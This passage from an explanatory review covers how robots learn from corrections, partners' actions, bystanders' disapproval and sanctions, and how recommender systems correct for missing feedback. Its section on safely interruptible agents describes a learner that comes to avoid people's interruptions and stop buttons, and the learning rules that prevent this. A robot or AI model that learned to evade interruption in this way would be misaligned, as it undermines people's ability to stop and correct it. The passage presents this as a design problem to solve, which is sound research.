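People can also correct a robot by pushing it. According to an article on Robohub, most robots treat a push as a disturbance. If you grab the arm of a robot that is about to spill a drink, it will resume the same motion as soon as you let go. A robot could instead treat the push as evidence about what it should be doing.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, learn from physical corrections by comparing paths. When a person pushes, pulls or twists the robot's arm during part of a movement, their software generates slightly distorted versions of the path the person chose and trains a neural network to give the person's path a higher total reward than the distorted ones. Earlier methods could only adjust the weights of features engineers had listed in advance, such as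 the distance to a table. A network can in principle learn that people care about an unlisted feature, such as the angle of a chair leg.

Such methods assume that people correct a robot when it is about to make a mistake and leave it alone otherwise. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched a robot arm try to place coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times and could push it towards the right hole. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the other half. The participants believed that the arm was learning from them, but its movements were planned in advance.

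| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought people would trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people expect more of a robot that usually succeeds and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The threshold for correcting a robot therefore depends on the robot as well as the supervisor. At these rates, an average participant would have corrected the incompetent robot about 43 times and the competent one about 20 times. The competent robot had a third as many failures but got almost half as many corrections, so counting corrections would understate how much better it was.

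The rates in the table also show that silence is less reliable when the robot is incompetent. Of the trials that people left alone, about 26% would have been failures with the incompetent robot and about 1% with the competent one. Wang and colleagues instead report 4.1% and 7.1%, respectively, and advise against reading silence as approval when a robot is highly competent. Their figures don't fit the rates in the table, which support being most careful about silence early in training, when a robot still makes many mistakes.

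The study also varied how easy it was to guess where the arm was going. Predictable movements took a short, direct path, legible ones exaggerated the direction to make the goal obvious early, and illegible ones started towards the wrong hole. Legible motion did not significantly improve people's accuracy, though with ten people in each group the study could have missed a modest effect. When the motion was legible, people corrected the competent robot earlier, with 16% of its path still to go, compared with 4% for the incompetent one. Predictable motion gave a similar difference, but the researchers report none for illegible motion. An algorithm that infers the size of a mistake from how early someone corrected it would have to account for both the robot's record and its style of movement.

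### What a partner's own actions reveal

People working alongside a robot reveal preferences even when they don't touch it. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people made pizzas with a robot arm that passed them the ingredients. If the robot hands over the cheese and the person puts it aside until the sauce is on, they probably want the sauce first, though they may not think the mistake is worth pressing a "bad" button for.

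The method, PIE, assumes that the same list of preference weights w describes what a person wants from the robot and what they do themselves. The person's reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = R_goal(s, a) + γ w · φ(s, a)

R_goal is the reward for progress on the pizza, which the robot knows. The features φ record things such as whether the cheese went on before the sauce, and γ sets how much preferences matter compared with the goal (here it isn't a discount factor). People choose better actions more often, but not always:

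P(a | s) ∝ exp(β R(s, a))

A high β means the person nearly always picks the best action, and a β near zero means they choose almost at random. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to its partner wanting sauce first or cheese first, and the preferred order is worth 1 point more. If the partner then reaches for the sauce, the probability of "sauce first" rises to 73% with a β of 1, but only to 52% with a β of 0.1. With a β of 10, that single action would raise it to nearly 100%.

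Button presses fit into the same calculation. Each piece of feedback divides the possible actions into an accepted set and a rejected set, and its likelihood is

P(feedback | w) = sum of exp(β R) over accepted actions / sum of exp(β R) over all actions in both sets

When the person acts, the accepted set contains what they did and the rejected set contains everything else they could have done. When they press "good", the accepted set contains the robot's action and the rejected set contains its alternatives. Pressing "bad" swaps the two. PIE looks for the weights that maximize the product of the likelihoods of all the feedback so far. β can differ between actions and button presses.

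Candon and colleagues measured how far the estimated weights were from the true weights, and how often a robot using the estimated weights would not choose the best action.

| | Buttons only | Actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the weights, 100 simulated partners | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Error in the weights, 21 real people | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Wrong robot actions, 21 real people | 47% | 33% | 36% |

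In simulation, combining the two sources was clearly better. But the simulated partners chose their actions by the formula that PIE assumes, and they pressed the correct button after every step over ten pizzas. Real people made three pizzas, and a second robot had to remind them to press the buttons. Their results for the weights also favored the combination, but the differences between the three versions were not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On the more practical measure, actions alone did slightly better than both together. The researchers ran the learning on recordings after the sessions, so the robot did not adapt while people were working with it.

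The approach works better with a regular partner than with a bystander. Someone making a pizza with a robot wants the same pizza, so their actions are a good guide to what the robot should do. A bystander's actions are a worse guide because they may serve an unrelated goal, as when a man runs past a coffee cart to get to a meeting.

### Interruptions that should not change the policy

Some interruptions have nothing to do with how well a robot is behaving, for example when a cleaner stops it because the floor is wet. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch off the robot if it is outside and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owner still considers the outdoor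 job more important. Orseau and Armstrong asked which learning rules avoid this bias, so that the agent eventually chooses its actions as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

The answer depends on how the rule values the next step. Two standard rules move the value of an action towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in the next state
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action that the agent really takes next

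Suppose the cart can deliver a drink through the main corridor for a reward of 4 or through a side corridor for 3, each one step away, with a discount factor of 0.9. A cleaner stops half of its trips through the main corridor, and a stopped trip earns nothing. Sarsa averages over the stops and values the main corridor at 0.9 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 0) = 1.8. The side corridor is worth 2.7, so the cart learns to take it and avoid the cleaner. With Q-learning, the cart keeps using the main corridor, valued at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because the update counts only the best next action, which is never the forced stop.

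Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, and that Sarsa is too after a small change, which replaces the forced action in the update target with one drawn from the agent's own policy. The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so the probability of an interruption can approach 1 only gradually. If the cleaner stopped every trip from the first day, the cart would never learn that the main corridor was worth 4.

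This protection works only if interruptions stay out of the reward. If each stop subtracts a point, as in Luo and colleagues' method, Q-learning also learns to avoid stops. The cart should learn this when a supervisor stops it for driving badly, but not when a cleaner stops it because of a wet floor. If stops are left out of the reward, the cart would keep returning to a corridor where people had good reason to stop it. The designer has to decide which interruptions count as criticism, because the stop button sends the same signal whether or not the person pressing it meant to criticize the cart's driving.

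## Disapproval from bystanders and other third parties

Supervisors and partners usually want the robot to succeed at its task. Bystanders may not care about the task, and it can leave them worse off. A robot that learns only from its users gets no information about when it does.

Suppose someone orders coffee just before a meeting and the office cart drives fast to deliver it in time. The user gains 3 points from the fast trip, but five bystanders have to jump aside and lose 1 point each. A slow trip scores 0 for everyone.

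| Whose feedback the cart records | Score for the fast trip |
|---|---|
| The user's | +3 |
| The user's, and that of the one bystander who reacts | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| The user's, and that of all five bystanders | 3 − 5 = −2 |

The cart should drive slowly, but it will learn to drive fast unless at least four of the five react. Statistical correction can partly compensate for missing reactions, but it requires each person's probability of reacting.

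Third parties also provide information about shared norms. The woman who shook her head from her desk when the cart splashed a man was not harmed. If the cart counts her head shake as additional harm, it counts the splash twice. It makes more sense to treat her reaction as evidence of how bad the splash was and of what people in this office consider acceptable. However, one reaction is weak evidence of a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a contribution to a debate in psychology, contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate". A frown could mean either, but only the second makes a general claim about what is permissible.

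### Agents that learn norms from sanctions

A sanction is an act that punishes or rewards someone for their behaviour. Most evidence on learning from sanctions comes from simulations in which all the agents are programs.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses two games in which agents do best if they all work towards the same goal. In one, they plant and eat red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, the other half get twice as much from green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. In the other game, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. An agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and grey usually means it has been eating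 without working.

Agents can punish each other with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit while the mark lasts removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

Each agent trains a classifier on every sanctioning opportunity in the game, including those between other agents. An opportunity arises whenever one agent has another within range. If it fires, that counts as disapproval, and if it doesn't, that counts as approval. The classifier estimates the probability p that the group would punish what the agent now sees, and the agent then receives an extra reward:

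- +α if it fires and p is at least 0.5
- −β if it fires and p is below 0.5
- 0 if it does not fire

In the main experiments, β was twice α. The agents therefore had a reason to punish whatever the others punished, and they learned to avoid punishment through ordinary reinforcement learning.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these groups with agents that used the same learning algorithm without the extra reward, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. On average, the groups with classifiers coordinated better and earned more in both games, even after subtracting the reward they lost when punished. They punished about as often as the baseline in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from which behavior they punished. Agents in the cleaning game that learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves still beat the baseline, but did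 worse than agents that learned from everyone's.

Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who did not work, the classifier learned the pattern and the group kept enforcing it. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier after a fixed time, because when training continued, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One explanation they suggest is that once agents stop doing something, the classifier gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproved. An office cart could have the same problem if it went a few months without splashing anyone. Its recent data would contain no scowls about splashes, and a model retrained only on that data might start to treat them as harmless.

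Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, asked whether enforcing a pointless rule can help a group learn a useful one. Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and a hundred steps after an agent ate one, its later berries were worth only 1 point each.

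The researchers compared three conditions. With no rules, agents had to discover for themselves which berries were poisonous. With the important rule, an agent that ate a poisonous berry was marked with a colour change that the other agents could see. Any agent that punished it gained 15 points, and the marked agent lost 35. With the "silly rule", the same also applied to agents that ate one particular harmless berry. In every condition, an agent that punished an unmarked agent lost 20 points.

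Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because it took effect too long after they ate the berry. With either set of rules, they learned to avoid it because punishment came sooner, and groups earned more reward overall even though agents lost some by punishing. In the middle of training, groups that also had the silly rule earned more than groups with only the important rule. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant difference in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though only the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They suggest that the second taboo produced more offenders to practise punishing, so agents learned to punish earlier in training, which made it easier for others to learn what to avoid.

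The result about delay is useful for robots. If the cart leaves a puddle by the lift, someone may slip on it ten minutes later when the cart is elsewhere, but a bystander who sees the spill may object immediately. The benefit of silly rules probably doesn't carry over, because it depended on agents learning from scratch how to punish, and office workers already know how to complain. The researchers also fixed the reward for punishing and marked every offender without error. They say the beam could represent criticism or even a raised eyebrow, but a real raised eyebrow is much easier to miss or misread.

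The two taboos also carried the same punishment, so an agent could not tell from sanctions which berry was dangerous. Similarly, a robot that learns from disapproval can learn what people punish without learning whether the behaviour is harmful.

Robots could learn some norms without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), simulated agents inferred the rules by watching experienced agents. A cart could learn this way that people let others out of the lift before getting in. However, the simulated agents were built to comply with the norms they inferred, so the experiments did not show what would otherwise motivate them to comply.

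### How people judge a robot's driving

Experiments with real people test the more modest claim that software can predict how someone will rate a robot's movements. In *PARSNiP*, Zhou, Vroon and colleagues (2025) had 30 people walk along a taped path while an operator drove a wheeled robot near them. The path was 1.2 metres wide and the robot was 67 centimetres wide, which left little room for the person. Each person made eight walks. On some of them the robot blocked the way, squeezed the person to one side or suddenly sped up, and on one it stood still. The participants had agreed to take part but were not using the robot for anything, so their position was much like that of bystanders.

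The participants then watched their walks in two-second clips and rated the robot's behaviour from −3 (completely inappropriate) to 3 (completely appropriate). They also reported their emotions and how much attention they had been paying. The dataset contains 922 clips. The most common complaints were about the robot blocking the path (173 clips), squeezing the available space (112) and making sudden changes (110). Three people seemed uncomfortable even when the robot was stationary, and one stayed positive whatever it did.

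Zhou and colleagues trained models to separate clips rated 2 or 3 from the rest.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Movements of the person and the robot | 63% |
| Movements, plus emotion and attention predicted from them | 68% |
| Movements, plus emotion and attention as reported by the person | 79% |

Their precision and recall figures imply that a model that always predicted the larger class would have been right on about 56% of the clips. A robot in a corridor could not match the 79% accuracy, because it cannot give people questionnaires. That figure may also be inflated, because people reported their emotions and judged the robot in the same sitting, so one answer could have influenced the other. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation but do not report testing on people excluded from the training data, so accuracy on new people could be lower in all three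 cases.

Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, had 60 people in virtual reality follow a robot through a warehouse. The robot alternated between driving sensibly and either spinning on the spot or heading the wrong way. From time to time the simulation paused, and people rated the robot from 1 to 5 for competence, surprise and the clarity of its intentions. The researchers then asked 100 online judges to predict these ratings from eight-second reconstructions, and compared them with several kinds of model. These are the F1 scores for competence, where random guessing scored between 0.17 and 0.19:

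| Information | Online judges | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's face | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Positions, gaze, obstacles and destination | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Faces were nearly useless for judging competence, although they helped the models somewhat with surprise and intentions. On people not in the training data, the average F1 score was 0.25 for predicting the exact rating and 0.62 for telling low ratings from all others. The second score is higher partly because there were two possible answers instead of five.

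The researchers also took a real robot to two indoor sites at Yale and asked passing pedestrians to follow it. Forty-five agreed and gave 235 sets of ratings. Their faces were often out of the robot's view, so the models used only positions and movement. The models reached an F1 score of 0.61 when classifying competence ratings as low or higher, and 0.56 when trained only on virtual reality data. Results varied widely between people, each of whom contributed only about five examples.

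Zhang and colleagues recommend that robots track people's bodies before trying to read their faces. This is sensible for a cart, but the scores are not evidence that robots can infer people's opinions by tracking their bodies. The models had the destination's location, so they could detect that the robot was driving away from it regardless of what the follower did.

Engineers are starting to use such predictions to change how robots drive. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses the virtual-reality recordings to modify the robot's behaviour when its follower would rate it poorly. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly used perceived competence to evaluate predictions, without adapting the robot's driving as it went along. But all the ratings in those recordings come from the person the robot is guiding. Like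 the fast coffee cart, a guide robot that forced everyone else to jump aside could still get excellent ratings from its follower.

### Criticism in front of a bystander

A bystander's presence can change what counts as good behaviour even if the bystander never reacts. *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026) studied 40 people who took a short Japanese lesson from a robot. Partway through, a member of the research team came in, sat about two metres away and pretended to be busy writing. The robot then made the same two rude remarks to every participant, however well they had done. One was "I didn't know that Japanese pronunciation could be butchered like that."

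For half the participants, the robot said this aloud. For the other half, it looked around for the bystander, turned its body and screen away from that person, and displayed the same words silently.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Spoken aloud | Shown silently |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of privacy | 3.36 | 5.84 |
| Social competence | 3.53 | 4.85 |
| Participant's embarrassment | 3.85 | 2.75 |

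The differences in privacy awareness and social competence were statistically significant, but the difference in embarrassment was not (p = 0.13). With 20 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large effects, so silent delivery may still have reduced embarrassment. The researchers assigned people to the two groups alternately, not at random. Only 12 of the 20 people who saw the silent version believed the robot had noticed the bystander.

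The robot did not learn anything from the bystander, who had been told not to react. Its designers decided in advance that criticism should be private. The study is still relevant to learning because a tutor trained on bystanders' frowns could also come to deliver criticism silently, since bystanders will not frown at an insult they cannot hear. The student would gain some privacy, but the remark would be just as rude, and some participants in the silent group complained about the rudeness.

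### Whose disapproval should count

If a robot learns from everyone around it, someone has to decide how much each person's disapproval should count. A man who has coffee spilled on his sleeve by a robot cart has an obvious claim. Someone who only finds the cart ugly or its jokes vulgar has a weaker one, though most people would probably want a robot to avoid offending a whole office for no reason.

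Disapproval from prejudiced onlookers is harder to handle. Suppose the cart waits so that a cleaner does not have to back up a heavy trolley. Waiting is worth 2 points to the cleaner and delays nobody, but three onlookers frown because they think cleaners should make way. If each frown counts as −1, waiting scores 2 − 3 = −1, and the cart learns to make cleaners back up.

One solution is to weight reactions by stake, meaning how much the person stands to gain or lose:

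total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Here r is the value of each person's reaction and w is its weight, which depends on that person's stake. The onlookers lose nothing when the cart waits, so their weights are 0 and waiting scores +2. This method also protects small groups. If the cart parks on a ramp and blocks one wheelchair user, her reaction counts heavily even if 40 other people walk past without minding.

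The main objection to stake weighting is that the robot has to know people's stakes before it can weigh their reactions, but it was supposed to learn about harm from those reactions. A camera can measure how close the cart came to somebody's feet, but its footage doesn't show that a man's bad back makes it painful to jump aside, or that the learner in a language lesson would hate to be overheard. Stake weighting can also discard useful objections from people who speak up for someone else. The woman at her desk has no stake in the splash, but her head shake may be the only sign of it if the man was facing away from the camera. The system can keep that information by using her reaction to estimate the man's loss without adding a loss of her own.

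The alternative is to follow group agreement, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier does by predicting what the group would punish. This makes good statistical sense because individual disapproval is noisy. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much of it arises simply because familiar behaviour makes observers feel good, unfamiliar behaviour makes them feel bad, and they treat others accordingly. In experiments, people angered by an unrelated video punished more than people made happy by one. If the paper is right, some people frown at a new cart only because it is new.

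Agreement among bystanders filters out some of this noise. Suppose a frown is as informative about a broken norm as it was about close passes in the earlier example, where one frown raised the probability from 50% to 75%. Three independent frowns would raise it from 50% to 96%. But if the other two people frowned only because they saw the first one do it, the probability should stay at 75%. Reactions spread this way among groups at the hallway coffee robot. Agreement also wouldn't filter out reactions to novelty or reactions based on prejudice, since both can affect many people at once.

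The stronger objection is that a group can agree on a bad norm. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that real norms may discriminate unfairly against whole classes of people, and their own agents sometimes enforced the planting of berries that none of them wanted. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that robots trained on a society's norms may perpetuate ones that people are abandoning, though it is mainly concerned with training on old texts such as children's stories. Live reactions are more current, but a robot that averages over several years of them would still lag behind changing norms.

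Agreement measured among bystanders may not represent the whole group. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes how informal rules about punishing violations vary substantially between societies. If some people in an international office think scowling at a mistake is rude, a cart trained on bystanders' reactions will learn mostly from those who don't.

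It is probably best to weigh disapproval by the stakes when somebody can get hurt, and by how much bystanders agree when the issue is a convention, such as which side of the corridor to use, where consistency matters more than the choice itself. Prejudice remains a problem because a frown doesn't show why someone disapproves. Designers can set some rules in advance that reactions can't change, such as having the cart give way to cleaners and managers alike.

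### Reactions meant to steer the robot

People who know that a robot learns from their reactions can manipulate it. Suppose the cart makes ten trips a day and one employee wants it out of the west corridor. She scowls at every trip, so the cart records −10 a day. In the east corridor, 20 people mind the cart as much as she does, but each shows it on only 2% of trips, for an average of −4 a day. A cart that uses reactions as its reward will move to the east corridor, where it bothers 20 people instead of one.

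A camera may not be able to tell a bystander's deliberate scowls from spontaneous ones, so she could feign disapproval for her own gain. Simulated agents can misuse punishment in a similar way. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent can fire at a rival just to get its berries, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers may at first have learned something like "punish anyone who might compete with you for a berry". They also suggest that people and machines could one day use the same public record of sanctions, with human drivers honking at self-driving cars or leaving one-star reviews. Anyone who wanted to slow down a competitor's cars could then honk at them.

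Penalizing false disapproval would help. The simulated agents lose reward when they punish against the group's pattern. When the researchers set this penalty below the value of an apple, so that an agent could gain from a selfish shot, the group earned slightly less, though the same experiment also changed the bonus for justified punishment. People in an office face no such penalty for scowling, and the office could hardly impose one.

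Limiting each person's influence on the cart would stop the woman in the west corridor, but the cart would have to recognise her, which creates a new privacy problem. Following group agreement would also stop her unless she recruited her friends. Weighting feedback by each person's stake helps when the cart can check the facts, for example that it passed three metres from her and never slowed her down.

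None of these measures can fully separate sincere reactions from strategic ones. Cui and colleagues cite cognitive science research that treats facial expressions as tools for regulating social interactions. On that view, a frown at someone who stands too close is partly an attempt to make them back off, so a filter that removed every attempt to influence the cart would also remove many honest complaints.

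## Correcting for who reacts and who stays silent

Robots often fail to detect that someone dislikes what they did, because the person didn't frown or the camera was pointing elsewhere. Designers of recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, have worked on a similar problem for about twenty years. They know what people clicked on and how long they watched, but seldom what people thought of it. Some of their corrections for missing reactions also apply to robots, but they have found that even a corrected count can be a poor measure of what people want.

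### A missing click is not a dislike

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for television shows that used only records of what people had watched. Someone who has never watched a show may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out when it was on. A record of watching is also ambiguous, since the viewer may have been asleep.

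Their model therefore keeps two numbers for every pair of viewer and show. The preference p is 1 if the person has watched any of the show and 0 otherwise. The confidence c determines how much weight that preference gets:

c = 1 + αr

Here r is how many times the person has watched the show in full, so 0.7 means 70% of it, and α is a constant that worked well at 40. A show that someone has watched twice gets a preference of 1 with a confidence of 81, while one they have never watched gets a preference of 0 with a confidence of 1. Training minimises the sum of c × (p − prediction)² over all pairs, plus a penalty against overfitting, so a mistake about the first show adds 81 times as much to the sum as an equally large mistake about the second.

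This is more cautious than treating silence as approval, as some methods for learning from interventions do. But it gives every silence the same weight, so the office cart would treat a calm man looking straight at it the same as a woman with her back turned.

### Clicks depend on position

A missing click means more if the person saw the item. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) used an eye tracker to record which search results people looked at. Students answered ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, starting each with a Google search. They looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more often.

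The first result might have been better, so in a second round the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students. On swapped pages where judges rated the second result more relevant, students clicked only the first result in ten cases and only the second in seven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that students trusted Google's order over their own judgement.

Clicks also depended on the alternatives. When the researchers reversed the whole list, students clicked on results that were less relevant on average. A click therefore roughly means that the student judged a result better than the others they looked at, so it is a mistake to count it as a fixed amount of approval.

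Joachims and colleagues had more success with comparisons. If someone skips the second search result and clicks on the third, they probably saw both and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way matched a judge's 80.8% of the time, while two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. But this rule only produces preferences that contradict the existing order, so an algorithm trained on them tends to reverse the list.

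### Dividing by the display probability

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses a statistical correction called inverse propensity weighting. In its simplest model, a result's propensity is the probability that the user looks at it, and each click counts as 1 divided by the propensity. If people look at the tenth result 10% of the time, one click there counts as ten, to make up for the nine people who would have clicked if they had looked.

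For a robot, the propensity corresponds to the display probability of a harm. The estimated share of passes that harm someone is then

(1/n) × (y₁/d₁ + y₂/d₂ + … + yₙ/dₙ)

where n is the number of passes, yᵢ is 1 if the robot recorded a reaction to harm on pass i and 0 if it didn't, and dᵢ is the display probability for that pass. To see why this works, let hᵢ be 1 if the pass harmed someone and 0 otherwise. On average, yᵢ equals hᵢ × dᵢ, so yᵢ/dᵢ equals hᵢ on average. The estimate is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions, though any single estimate may be far off.

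Suppose the office cart meets one person per trip and can take either of two routes. On route A, people walk towards the cart and the camera sees their faces. Route B runs behind a row of desks, where the cart bumps chairs and the camera mostly sees the backs of heads.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 10% | 30% |
| Display probability | 90% | 20% |
| Recorded reactions | 9% | 6% |
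| Recorded reactions divided by display probability | 10% | 30% |
| Standard error of that estimate after 100 trips | 3 points | 12 points |

A cart that minimises recorded reactions will choose route B, which harms three times as many people. Dividing each route's recorded reaction rate by the probability that a harmed person there shows a reaction recovers the true rate of harm.

The confidence weights from the television recommender would not have helped. With α at 40, each reaction has a confidence of 41 and each silence a confidence of 1. For each route, the single prediction that best fits its 100 trips is then (9 × 41) / (9 × 41 + 91) ≈ 0.80 for route A and (6 × 41) / (6 × 41 + 94) ≈ 0.72 for route B. Both numbers are far too high to be harm rates. That wouldn't matter if the routes were in the right order, but B still wrongly comes out as less harmful than A.

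The correction makes the estimate less certain. The standard error for route B is √(0.06 × 0.94 / 100) / 0.2 ≈ 0.12, because dividing by 0.2 multiplies the random variation in the count by five along with the count itself. Route B would need about 1,400 trips to give an estimate as precise as route A gives with 100. In Joachims and colleagues' simulations, ignoring the bias worked better than correcting it when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the corrected method kept improving, while the uncorrected one hardly improved.

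Clipping is a compromise that raises very small propensities to a minimum. If the cart never divides by less than 0.3, its estimate for route B falls to 20% on average, with a standard error of 8 points. This estimate is too low, but it varies less than the unclipped one and still ranks route B as worse than route A.

An accurate estimate also requires the right display probability. If the engineers believe that route B's display probability is 10% when it is really 20%, the estimate doubles to 60%. If they believe it is 40%, the estimate halves to 15%. The simulations showed a similar asymmetry for search results, where underestimating small propensities could do much more damage than overestimating them. This is less reassuring for a cart, because overestimating the display probability always understates harm. If the engineers put route B's display probability above 60%, the cart would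 again prefer route B to route A.

### When the correction fails

The proof requires every harm to have some chance of producing a recorded reaction. If the camera never sees people behind the cart, their display probability is 0, and no weight can correct for their missing reactions, because zero recorded reactions are consistent with any amount of harm.

The display probability must also depend only on things the system can observe. Suppose half the people in a corridor are in a hurry. The cart blocks 50% of them, but they rush on, and only 10% of those it blocks react. It blocks 10% of the others, and 50% of those react. The cart then records reactions from 5% of each group. If it can tell who is hurrying, it calculates blocking rates of 5% / 0.1 = 50% for the first group and 5% / 0.5 = 10% for the second, which average to the correct overall rate of 30%. If it can't, and divides by the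 average display probability of 30%, it gets about 17%. This estimate is too low because the people the cart blocks most often are the least likely to react.

Doubly robust methods combine inverse propensity weighting with a second model that fills in the missing feedback, as *StableDR* (2022) explains. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that both doubly robust methods and inverse propensity weighting alone are biased if something unobserved influences both the feedback and the chance of seeing it. Using a small set of unbiased ratings to tune the propensity model and the fill-in model removes only part of the bias.

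False alarms are a further problem, and one that affects robots more than search engines. Joachims and colleagues proved that mistaken clicks don't change which ranking system comes out best, given enough data. But the proof relies on the fact that every ranking fills the same positions, so random clicks add the same amount to every system's score. Routes have no such property. Suppose route B were completely harmless, but 5% of the people on it frowned at something on their screens and the camera caught it. Dividing by 0.2 would give an estimated harm rate of 25%, and the cart would avoid a perfectly good route. If the engineers know the false alarm rate f, they can use

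harm rate = (recorded rate − f) / (d − f)

With a true harm rate of 30%, the cart would record reactions from 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5% of people, and the formula gives (9.5 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 30%. But as f approaches d, the estimate becomes useless because the cart records reactions from harmed and unharmed people at nearly the same rate. Current face-based detectors may often be close to that point.

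All of this assumes known display probabilities, which search engines can measure by experiment. On a live search engine for scientific articles, Joachims and colleagues spent seven days swapping the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions, then compared how often people clicked on the same article in different positions. People were only about 12% as likely to look at a result near the bottom as at the top one. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) reports an earlier finding that a click model's parameters can be recovered only if swaps of documents connect all the positions, because otherwise a bad result in a good position can produce the same data as a good result in a bad one.

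The same problem applies to the cart. Recorded reactions on 6% of trips could mean that it harms 30% of people and 20% of those harmed show it, or that it harms 10% and 60% of those show it. The engineers can't move an identical splash from one corridor to another to find out which, so they need a separate measure of harm, such as a sensor that registers spills or a short question to a random sample of the people the cart has passed. They could also use this data to calibrate their estimates, so that harms estimated to have a 20% chance of producing a visible reaction do produce one 20% of the time. *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation* (2023) found that calibration reduced bias and improved recommendations on two standard datasets, one about coats and one from Yahoo.

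Results on real clicks are mixed. Propensity weighting substantially improved the search engine for scientific articles, but *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024) tested the usual corrections on a large set of click logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found no clear improvement in ranking. When experts judged the results, every method trained on clicks did worse than simple baselines such as BM25, an old formula based on matching words. There may also be a theoretical limit, since *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) shows that existing methods can't guarantee unbiased results for every plausible way people click. The correction is mathematically sound, but its accuracy depends on the model of human behaviour behind it, and researchers understand frowns at robots much less well than clicks on search results.

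### Engagement and what people say they want

Even if the display probabilities are exactly right, the correction only recovers how many people would have reacted if every reaction had been visible. That number is useful if the reaction reflects something people care about. Recommender systems provide the best evidence on how often reactions fail to reflect what people care about.

Watch time is a simple case. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) calls it the standard implicit measure of interest, but longer videos get more of it whether or not people like them. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) tracked what the video app Kuaishou showed its users over 11 months while it was trying to raise watch time, and found that the mix shifted steadily towards longer videos. Comparing videos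 only with others of similar length reduces this bias, but it can't separate videos people enjoyed from those they merely failed to switch off.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent looking. The researchers showed users both sets mixed together and asked them directly whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

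Overall, they rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent tweets, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

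Milli and colleagues then picked the ten tweets that each person said they valued most. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So asking people what they want gives different results from watching what they do, and they aren't necessarily fairer. The study also looked at users at only one point in time, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

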